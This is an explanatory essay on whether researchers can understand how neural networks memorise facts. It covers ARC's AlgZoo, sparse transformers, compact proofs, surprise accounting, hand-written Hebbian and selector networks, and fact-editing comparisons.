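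Researchers can also fail to interpret a small model, even with months to study it. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of test cases containing networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, which ARC trained on simple tasks. In the task ARC has studied longest, a network reads a sequence of random numbers and has to give the position of the second largest.

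These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time. After each number x, the network updates the outputs h of its hidden neurons:

new h = max(0, A·h + b·x)

A and b hold the weights, and a final set of weights turns the last h into one score per position. ARC put substantial effort into three of these networks.

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
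|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | only partly |

ARC's standard is that an explanation must let us estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random testing would with the same amount of computing. For the ten-weight network, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. The network is always right in four of these regions. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when x₀ and x₁ are almost the same. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of samples to be as precise.

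In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out what five of the 16 neurons do. One computes the largest number so far minus the latest number. Another does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest. After the inputs 0.3, 1.2 and 0.5, the first of these neurons outputs 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so 0.5 is not the largest. The other ignores 1.2 and outputs 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so 1.2 is the only number larger than 0.5, and 0.5 is the second largest. Most of the other 11 neurons have many more connections, and ARC couldn't use its partial understanding to estimate the network's accuracy well.

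ARC used the same idea to write the weights of a larger network by hand. It has 22 hidden neurons, or 726 weights in the same design, and is 99% accurate. Despite its size, it is easier to understand than the trained network because ARC chose what its neurons compute.

The trained network's inputs are random real numbers that practically never repeat, so memorisation can't make it hard to explain. Greater size doesn't always make ARC's task harder either. The estimates in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* significantly outperform random testing when the networks are wide. Those networks have random weights, though, and extending the method to trained ones is a further step.

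### Wider networks with fewer connections

Training can also produce large networks that are easier to read than small ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections.

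To measure how readable a model is, researchers wrote 20 small tasks. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could without letting the error rise above a fixed level, then counted the remaining connections. The circuits left in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a piece of text with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task needs only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

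Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. This happened both in the complete model and in ordinary models of similar ability, so their explanation also held for inputs they had not used to find it.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that making models wider without adding nonzero weights made them both more capable and more interpretable, and concludes that larger models could be both. The wider models were more interpretable even though they take more bits to write down. We have to record the position of each nonzero weight, which takes about 10 bits if there are a thousand possible positions and about 20 if there are a million.

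In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and checked on new text whether this recovered at least 75% of its effect. By their strictest count, 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had a rule that passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no such rule, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

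A small circuit can also be misleading, because deleting the right parts of a large network can apparently make the rest do something new. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated most of the reduction in circuit size, then used the same kind of pruning on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". The model had never learned this task, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that did it correctly more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 parts.

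In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The pruned circuits often chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. They therefore failed when both names had the same gender, whereas the original model was right 81% of the time in those cases. Drori set the deleted parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their average values, and he suspects that this made the circuits less faithful. He blames the pruning method rather than sparse training.

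Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues' tasks follow simple rules, so it is still unclear whether sparsity would make stored facts readable too, though it might if it produced something like one neuron per athlete.

### Proofs that avoid checking every case

Drori's nonsense circuit shows that an explanation has to be accurate as well as short. We can measure both by turning the explanation into a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves exactly how accurate it is, even if we don't understand how it works. If we do understand it, we should be able to prove something similar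 with less work.

The networks attend more to larger numbers, then copy whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. Because attention averages the contributions of the four numbers, a proof can skip most inputs and consider only sequences with at most three different numbers. For example, the network must be right on 10, 20, 21, 5 if it is right on every sequence that ends in 5, has 21 as its largest number and contains at most one other value, either 10 or 20.

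An even shorter proof treats all sufficiently small numbers as a group, because they get little attention. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers as a group | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they must allow for the worst possible combination of whatever they leave out. Some proofs of about two million operations guarantee almost nothing. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, apparently because they did not fully understand how the weights carry out the copying. When their simplified picture of the attention was more accurate, proofs of the same length gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025)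 therefore treats such proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

This kind of saving is impossible when the labels are random. If a proof about a memorising network leaves out an image, that image's label could be anything, so the proof has to count it as an error. Checking 45,000 of 50,000 images can prove that accuracy is at least 90%, but not that it is any higher. Understanding the weights might reduce the computation needed for each check, but the proof still has to include every label.

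### Charging an explanation for its length

ARC doubts that anyone can prove much about large networks, because a proof has to allow for every way in which their parts might interact. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes explanations that assume there is no further pattern until somebody points one out. Mathematicians reason like this when they expect one digit of π in ten to be a zero, although nobody has proved it. To score such an explanation, ARC adds up two quantities in bits:

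total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is how much information it takes to state the patterns it relies on. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the facts still are once we know those patterns.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. If each output were a coin toss, that would be 256 bits of surprise. It takes one bit to specify that the last gate is an OR and not an AND. An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so each "true" then carries only about 0.415 bits of surprise. Further patterns reduce the total to 23 bits.

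| Patterns noticed | Cost of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the arrangement of the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pairing of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, these patterns show that the lower half of the circuit computes the opposite of the upper half. The last gate therefore combines a statement with its negation, and one of the two is always true.

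When a network has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes, no pattern reduces the total of the explanation's length and the surprise that remains. Without an explanation, the surprise is about 166,000 bits, the information in the labels. Listing all the labels removes that surprise, but the list is also about 166,000 bits long, so the total stays the same.

When a network memorises facts, ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total in bits. It calls a network fully understood when that total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that went into the network. The ten-weight network in AlgZoo meets this standard, because its explanation takes about 40 bits and training plausibly had to select about that much. More than half of the explanation's bits are for the two regions where a₀ and a₁ nearly coincide.

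The random-label network arguably passes too. Weights chosen without looking at the labels would have a 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of fitting all 50,000, so training must have contributed about 166,000 bits of selection. Running the network on every training image accounts for all of those bits. By this standard, we could fully understand a random-label network with over a million weights just by testing it on its training set, while the 432-weight network remains unexplained. This makes some sense, because the only fact to explain about the random-label network is its accuracy on a finite list, whereas the small network is accurate on an unlimited supply of new sequences, which nobody can test one by one.

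### Random labels have no shorter description

A counting argument shows that random labels usually have no explanation much shorter than the list of labels itself. Suppose we label ten drawings "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. This can produce 1,024 different tables of labels, each ten bits long. There are only 62 strings of one to five bits, and each can describe only one table. So whatever code we use, at most 62 of the 1,024 tables, or 6%, can have a description at most half as long as the table. With 20 drawings, the share falls to 0.2%.

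For 50,000 images and ten classes, fewer than one table of labels in 2¹⁶⁰⁰ has a description even 1% shorter than 166,000 bits. This holds for any language fixed in advance, including English, mathematical notation and computer code. Having the images doesn't make a shorter description possible, because the labels are unrelated to them.

Accepting some errors doesn't make the account much shorter. One that gives the right label for 90% of the images, without saying which ones, still needs about 127,000 bits. If the labels are true, however, a rule such as counting corners can replace most of the list of labels.

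If understanding something means finding a description shorter than a list of the facts, nobody can understand what a network trained on random labels does on its dataset. But the list of labels is still a far shorter description of that behaviour than the network's weights are. The small Inception network's weights take up over 300 times as many bits as the labels.

### Taking the dataset as given

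The strongest reply to this argument is that the explanation doesn't need to include the labels, because the experimenters wrote them down before training began. Given those labels, "it returns the stored label" fully explains the network's answers on the dataset, and that explanation stays one line long whether there are 50,000 images or 50 billion. Similarly, we think someone can understand a telephone directory without being able to recite it.

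The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the data when given something else as input. For random labels, the complexity is about 166,000 bits, but it is close to zero given the dataset. A comment on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* suggests measuring explanations of rare behaviour in a similar way, by counting only what they add to an explanation of the model's general behaviour.

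Whether we can take the dataset as given depends on the case. It seems fair in a random-label experiment, because we have the dataset and nobody hopes to learn anything from its contents. A bank with an archive of its past loan decisions is in a similar position. But usually nobody has a list of the facts a language model has memorised, and finding out what they are may be the reason for studying the model. In that case, the explanation "it returns the stored facts" is of little use, because it doesn't tell us which facts are stored.

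Even with the dataset, the one-line account doesn't explain how the weights produce the answers or what the network does on inputs outside it. The same account is true of all twenty of Attri and Guth's networks, although they classify new photographs differently.

A short description can specify a network completely and exactly without explaining how it works. Given the dataset, the training program and its random starting numbers determine every weight, at least if the computer's arithmetic is reproducible. The program is short, and we can generate the starting numbers from a single seed, so "Run this program with seed 7" specifies the whole network, including its answers to every possible photograph.

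### A short program for perfect chess

*An Analogy for Interpretability*, an online post, uses a chess program to show how little a short description may tell us. The program lists every possible continuation to the end of the game and marks each final position as a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can reach from it. This gives the result of perfect play from the opening position and the moves that lead to it, so the program can play perfectly.

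Anyone can understand the procedure from that description, but nobody could run it, because the number of possible move sequences grows exponentially. White has 20 possible first moves, and there are 400 ways to play the first two moves and 8,902 ways to play the first three. The program is in effect a short set of instructions for building a huge lookup table with the best move for every position, and an opponent would need that table to predict the program's next move.

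The chess table is too large for any computer to store, but a paragraph can describe it, whereas the random-label table fills only about 21 kilobytes and has no description much shorter than that. The chess description can be short only if the program has a fixed rule for choosing between equally good moves, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. If the program chose at random, the description would have to record every such choice and would be enormous too.

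We can make the same search useful to a person by changing the game. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last one wins. Working backwards, a player facing one or two counters wins, a player facing three loses, a player facing four or five wins, and a player facing six loses. This pattern continues, so the best move is always to leave a multiple of three. With 100 counters, we know the program will take one. This rule is as short as the description of the search, but a person can apply it in seconds, and nobody knows such a rule for chess.

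An explanation meant to help us predict a model therefore has to be quick to use as well as short. ARC's test for AlgZoo accounts for this by comparing each estimate with random tests that use the same amount of computing. The table of random labels is long, but a person can quickly look up any training image in it, whereas the training program and its seed are short but require repeating the whole training run to get a single answer. The table has no entry for a photograph outside the dataset, and the quickest known way to find the network's answer for such a photograph is to run the network.

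## Does being able to write the weights by hand count as understanding?

Rerunning a training program with the same seed can reproduce a memorising network exactly, but doing so doesn't show how the weights store the labels. Some researchers therefore propose a harder test, under which we understand how a network memorises if we can write the weights of an equally good one by hand, without training.

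Theorists have long known how to write weights by hand that memorise a dataset, but some of their networks need a neuron for every example, and others need weights hundreds of digits long. Writing the weights by hand counts as understanding only if the resulting network stores about as many examples as a trained network of the same size, using weights of ordinary precision.

### A memory made of sums

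A group at Stanford treats each fact as a pair of vectors, a key and a value. For "the capital of France is Paris", the key stands for France and the value for Paris. In an image classifier, the key would be an image and the value its label. The network has to turn each key into an output that is more similar to the right value than to any other. Similarity here is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors position by position and adds up the results.

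The group starts from an idea of the 1970s, the Hebbian memory, whose name honours the psychologist Donald Hebb. Given an input q, it adds up all n stored values, each weighted by the similarity between its key and q:

output = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + vₙ(kₙ·q)

Suppose the memory holds three pictures. Pictures 1 and 2 have the label "cat" and picture 3 has the label "dog". Each has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0.6 with each of the others. The table gives the score of each label, first with these dot products and then with their squares.

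| Input | Cat | Dog | Cat, squared | Dog, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0.6 | 1 + 0.36 = 1.36 | 0.36 |
| Picture 2 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 + 1 = 1.36 | 0.36 |
| Picture 3 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | 1 |

The plain memory wrongly labels picture 3 a cat, because two weak resemblances together outweigh one perfect match. Squaring the similarity scores shrinks the weak ones and leaves the perfect match at 1, so the memory then labels all three pictures correctly.

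*MLPs are Hebbians* gives a recipe for a network that does this. Each hidden neuron r multiplies two weighted sums of its input, much as the "gated" neurons in recent language models do:

φᵣ(x) = (aᵣ·x)(gᵣ·x)

The weights in aᵣ and gᵣ are random and stay fixed. If we run a stored key k and a new input q through the same neuron and multiply the two results, we get (k·q)² on average, because (aᵣ·k)(aᵣ·q) averages to k·q and so does the same product with gᵣ. A single neuron gives a very noisy estimate of the square, but averaging over m neurons reduces the error in proportion to 1/√m.

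That leaves the output weights, which come from one sum over the facts:

B = [v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + … + vₙφ(kₙ)ᵀ] / m

In the example, the weight from neuron r to "cat" is φᵣ(k₁) + φᵣ(k₂), divided by m. For a new input, the network's output is approximately the sum of the stored values, each weighted by the squared similarity between its key and the input. Garcia, Liu and colleagues call this a soft lookup in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, and it resembles a nearest-neighbour vote in which every stored example takes part. We can therefore predict roughly what the network will answer for any input, including ones it has never stored, unlike with a network trained on random labels.

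### How much the memory holds

The right value wins as long as the other facts don't drown it out. If the keys and values point evenly in all directions, the right value leads every rival by at least about

1 − C√(n log n / (md))

where d is the length of a key and C is a constant. The 1 comes from the matching fact and the rest is interference from the others. Since the network has about 3md weights, four times as many weights halve the interference. To keep it below 1, the number of weights has to grow in proportion to n log n. With n possible values, that is also how the number of bits in the facts grows, so no recipe can have a better growth rate. Keys or values that cluster together raise the cost. But when the Stanford group took its keys and values from a middle layer of a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, the number of weights still grew at about this rate.

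A growth rate does not include the constant factor, which is still smaller for trained networks. The group's best version needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained network that stores the same facts. An earlier hand-written design by other researchers needs 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the group's version.

The best version is also less transparent than the formula above. In the plain recipe, each fact adds one term to B that doesn't depend on the other facts, so we can delete a fact by subtracting its term. The improved versions come closer to trained networks by correcting for patterns of neuron activity that many keys share. The best one also chooses the input weights by solving least-squares problems instead of drawing them at random. Both steps depend on the whole set of keys, so a fact no longer makes a separate contribution, which was part of what made the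 plain recipe easy to understand.

### An encoder and a decoder

The group's previous design, described by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, relied on solving equations from the start. It splits the network into an encoder, which turns each key into a short code, and a decoder, which expands the code into an output. The code needs only about log n numbers, because a random projection to that many dimensions usually preserves which value an output matches best.

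Dugan, Garcia and colleagues explain the encoder with a toy case in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*. Each input has a 1 at one position, a −1 at another and zeros elsewhere. A ReLU sets the −1 to zero, so only the neuron at the position of the 1 stays active. The network multiplies that neuron's output by a weighted sum of the input, which depends on the position of the −1. To make the network output 7 for the input (1, 0, −1), we set neuron 1's weight for position 3 to −7, because −7 × −1 = 7. The other weights are set the same way, so together they are the table of answers with the signs reversed.

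For ordinary keys, Dugan and colleagues choose the weights inside the ReLU at random. The output is then linear in the remaining weights, so they can find those weights by solving a linear system with one equation per key for each number in the code.

This construction needed about 20 times as many parameters as trained networks. The Hebbian version needed 6 to 10 times as many, which seems like an improvement, although the figures come from separate experiments. The group can also calculate how well the Hebbian version tolerates inexact keys. This matters because an MLP inside a transformer receives its input from an attention layer, which never delivers exactly the stored key, so an MLP can reproduce its table perfectly and still fail in use. In one of the group's experiments, a trained MLP gave the right value for every fact when tested alone, but the transformer around it reached only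 about 90%. The right value has to score higher than the others by a clear margin, and the formula above predicts that margin.

### Building instead of dissecting

*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, proposes studying models "constructively, by directly building systems with interpretable and provable mechanisms", rather than taking the usual approach of examining a trained model. Garcia and colleagues likewise offer a "constructive, rather than mechanistic" interpretability. They argue that they understand exactly how their MLPs store facts because they can write those MLPs down in closed form.

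This is true of the networks they build. It is harder to extend to trained networks, though the title *MLPs are Hebbians* suggests that it should apply to them too. The title refers to a theorem about any MLP of the kind described. If a Hebbian memory stores enough varied inputs with the MLP's outputs on them, and uses a suitable measure of similarity, it gives the same output as the MLP on every possible input.

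The theorem is exact, but it doesn't require the inputs to come from the training set. Given photographs it had never seen, the network would still equal a memory of those photographs. The theorem would also hold for an MLP that had learned a rule and memorised nothing. So it doesn't show that training stored the facts by this recipe, just as reading every neuron as a small lookup table doesn't show that a network memorises. The group lists whether the theory can explain the MLPs in pretrained language models as an open question.

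### A contest to beat training

In 2026, two interpretability researchers turned the proposal into a public challenge. Their networks read two tokens and have to output a label. The facts to memorise are random pairs of tokens, with labels assigned arbitrarily and in equal numbers, so there is no rule to find.

The organisers first trained a one-layer transformer with every combination of its parts switched on or off. Adding an MLP raised the number of facts it could learn by 60% to 373%, far more than any other part. The attention layer, which combines the two tokens, did no better than adding their vectors, so the organisers could reduce the network to one layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron has one weight for every first token and one for every second token, and it adds the two weights for the tokens it is given.

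Entrants must supply an algorithm that takes a list of facts and returns the weights. It may use formulas, greedy rules or even a standard regression, but not gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser. Without that restriction, anyone could train a network and call the training program a construction.

### Labels marked by silence

The organisers' own entry assigns each label a set of neurons. There are fewer neurons than labels, so the sets overlap, though no two are the same. The organisers make a label's neurons silent on its facts rather than active, because silent neurons all output exactly zero, while active ones can differ in strength.

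To set a neuron's input weights, the algorithm lists all the facts whose labels use that neuron. It gives a weight of −1 to the tokens that occur most often in the list. If neither token of a listed fact has received a −1, both get 0. All remaining tokens get +1. The weights of the two tokens in each listed fact then add up to zero or less.

Suppose a neuron serves only the label "red", whose facts are the pairs (a, x), (a, y) and (b, z). The most common first token, a, gets −1, which covers two of the facts. For the third, b and z get 0. All other tokens get +1. The neuron's outputs are as follows.

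| First token | x (+1) | y (+1) | z (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b (0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c (+1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The neuron outputs 0 for all three red facts, but also for (a, z), which isn't a red fact. Another of red's neurons therefore has to give a nonzero output for that pair. A second neuron with weights of −1 for x and y, 0 for b and z, and +1 for a outputs 0 for the red facts and 1 for (a, z).

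Each output weight is −1 if it connects a neuron to its own label and 0 otherwise. The right label's neurons are all inactive, so it scores exactly 0, and any label with at least one active neuron scores less. The network makes a mistake only when all the neurons of a wrong label are inactive too.

When the organisers required only 90% accuracy, the capacity of their hand-written networks grew with size almost as fast as that of trained networks, but the trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts. When they required every answer to be right, this ratio grew with network size and reached about 27. They then kept the hand-written input weights and trained only the output weights, which cut the ratio to about 3.5 at both levels of accuracy. This suggests that much of the original gap came from the crude output weights.

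### One neuron for every first token

The organisers kept the number of neurons below the number of tokens in the vocabulary because a much simpler construction stores every possible pair without error when there is one more neuron than there are tokens.

The hand-written network assigns one selector neuron to each first token. Each first token silences all selectors except its own by giving them a large negative weight. The second token then writes the label into the remaining selector, adding one if labels are numbered from 0 so that label 0 differs from a silenced selector's output. An extra neuron always outputs 1.

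The last step is to turn the number in the selector into a choice of label. If the active selector outputs s, one suitable score for label c is

2(c + 1)s − (c + 1)²

which is highest when c + 1 equals s. For a fact with label 2, the selector outputs 3. Labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 then score 5, 8, 9 and 8, and label 2 wins.

With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, this network stores 10,000 facts in 101 neurons and 20,200 input weights. Half of those weights are literally a lookup table. The weight from second token j to selector i stores the answer for the pair (i, j), and changing it changes only that fact, so a person could read and correct the network as easily as a table of the facts.

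The organisers think the selector network stores nearly as many facts as a network of its size can, but that training would be unlikely to find it. It activates only two neurons for each fact, and nothing similar appears in the networks the organisers trained. A network with a smaller hidden layer could use the same method for as many first tokens as it has selectors and ignore the rest.

One of the organisers later commented that AI agents, given the challenge as a prompt, had written constructions that stored about as many facts as trained networks, and sometimes slightly more. The organisers were still checking these constructions at the time. They had also given the agents a new aim, to find weights that look like the trained ones.

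### Equal scores, different weights

The new aim was necessary because a construction can match a trained network's score without working the same way. The organisers already had reason to think so from their first entry, whose input weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Networks trained on the same number of facts had weights in three blurred clusters, and those trained on as many facts as they could hold had weights spread much more widely. The trained networks also seemed to mark labels with patterns of active neurons, whereas the hand-written ones use silent neurons.

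A trained network's score is also an odd target because it depends on how well training happens to go. In one version of the organisers' transformer, training never got beyond 504 facts. A reader of the challenge then copied in the weights of a network of nearly the same design that had learned 672 facts, and the version got all 672 right. It had the capacity to store them, but gradient descent had not reached weights that did so. A hand-written construction might therefore equal or beat a trained network because it uses capacity that training leaves unused.

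Two other researchers compared a hand-written mechanism with a trained one. Their network has to recognise eight famous athletes. Given a first name and a surname, it should answer "famous" for real pairs such as Peyton Manning and "not famous" for mixtures such as Peyton Ruth.

In the hand-written version, each athlete's first name and surname share a three-digit binary code. Six neurons compare the codes of the two names, two for each digit position. In each pair, one neuron is active if both names have a 1 in that position, and the other if both have a 0. The number of active neurons therefore equals the number of matching digits, and the network outputs "famous" if that number exceeds 2.5.

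| Input | Code of first name | Code of surname | Active neurons | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 101 | 101 | 3 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 101 | 111 | 2 | not famous |
| Babe Jordan | 111 | 000 | 0 | not famous |

The scheme needs only 12 neurons for 64 athletes. The researchers then trained a network with six neurons, expecting it to have room for little besides this method. A couple of its neurons did work this way, but others worked in pairs, using a method the researchers hadn't thought of.

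In that method, each first name has a number and the matching surname has its opposite. For example, Babe is +1 and Ruth is −1, while Peyton is +2 and Manning is −2. The numbers for a real athlete's name add up to zero, but Peyton Ruth gives 2 − 1 = 1. One neuron responds to positive sums and the other to negative sums, and both lower the score for "famous" when they respond. Two neurons can handle any number of athletes, provided that no two share a first name or surname and the arithmetic is precise enough.

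Both methods give the right answers, but they preserve different information. The active neurons in the hand-written network identify the athlete, so a later layer could use them to look up a sport. With the cancelling numbers, every real athlete produces the same two zeros. Someone who had stopped at the hand-written network would have explained that network correctly and completely, but not the trained one. The comparison was still useful, because the researchers noticed the unexpected neurons by knowing what they were looking for. They then wrote a second network by hand that uses only the cancelling method.

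### More than one account of the same network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several mechanisms that contradict each other can all pass the usual checks against the trained weights, so these checks may not give a clear answer about whether a proposed mechanism is right.

Researchers trained a small MLP, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, which is the same task that the counting network and the difference network solve. The MLP was small enough for them to test every possible part of it, and they found 85 different parts that could each do the task perfectly alone.

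Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and testing both on the same network. The first algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1. The second checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is not, or the second is 1 and the first is not. Counting and taking a difference, by contrast, were the methods of two separate networks.

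Researchers tested two algorithms against a network by matching each algorithm's intermediate results with groups of neurons. They then replaced an intermediate result with its value from another input, made the corresponding replacement in the neurons, and checked whether the network and the algorithm still gave the same output. Both algorithms passed with a perfect score, and a total of 159 ways of matching them to neurons achieved that score.

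A network with six hidden neurons may be unusually ambiguous, and stricter tests might rule out some of these accounts. But the result weakens the case for treating a hand-built network as proof of understanding. Even if the challenge's agents find a construction whose neurons match the trained ones, another construction might match them equally well.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. One option they discuss is to accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network. Others are to demand stricter criteria or several independent kinds of evidence. Under the first option, a construction has to help us predict and control a memorising network, but it doesn't have to be the only true account of it.

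### Adding, removing and finding facts

A reader asked the organisers of the hand-coding challenge whether they wanted this understanding in order to store new facts, remove old ones cleanly, or find the facts in a layer that also contains general structure. One organiser answered that all three would be ideal, but finding the facts mattered most.

The strongest results so far are for adding and changing facts. The Stanford group trained a one-layer transformer to complete sentences about 16,384 books and their authors, with all the facts stored in a single MLP. To change some of the authors, the researchers replaced that MLP with a new one made from the corrected list. *MLPs are Hebbians* compares this with three methods that edit the existing weights. The results below are for changing 1,638 facts, a tenth of the total.

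| Method | Changed facts correct (%) | Other facts still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the MLP | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2 | 76.6 |
| MEMIT | 0.4 | 99.5 |
| ROME | 83.4 | 0.1 |

The other methods were designed for large language models and the researchers had to adapt them to this small one, but the difference is still large. ROME inserted most of the new facts but destroyed nearly all the old ones, while MEMIT preserved the old facts and inserted almost no new ones.

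It is less clear that replacing the MLP requires any understanding of the weights. The new MLP in this comparison was trained by gradient descent. One written with the group's least-squares formula also worked, with an overall score above 0.98, but it had to be twice as wide. The method needs the complete list of facts and a transformer that stores them all in one replaceable part. To get such a transformer, Dugan and colleagues removed the connections that let information bypass the MLP and froze some of the attention weights, so that the attention layer couldn't store facts itself. The method rewrites the whole set of facts rather than editing one, and nobody has a complete list of the facts stored in an ordinary language model.

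Removing a fact is trivial in some hand-written networks. In the selector network we overwrite one weight, and in the plain Hebbian memory we subtract one term. Researchers have mostly removed memorised material from trained networks in bulk. Merullo and colleagues deleted the parts of the weights with low curvature. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes a test run in which an AI agent found a direction in an image transformer's weights that could guide pruning to reduce unwanted memorisation. Neither method requires the ability to write a memorising network by hand.

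The constructions have helped least with finding facts. We know where a hand-written network keeps each fact only because we put it there. If we had the finished weights of a Hebbian memory but not the list of facts, each output weight would be a sum with a term for every fact, and we can't tell the terms from the sum. We could run a picture that might be in the memory through the network and look for an unusually strong response, but that would test the network's behaviour, which we can do without knowing how the weights were constructed. With a trained network, we don't even know whether the same construction applies. Garcia and colleagues still list extracting the knowledge in a pretrained model's MLPs among the problems they hope to solve.
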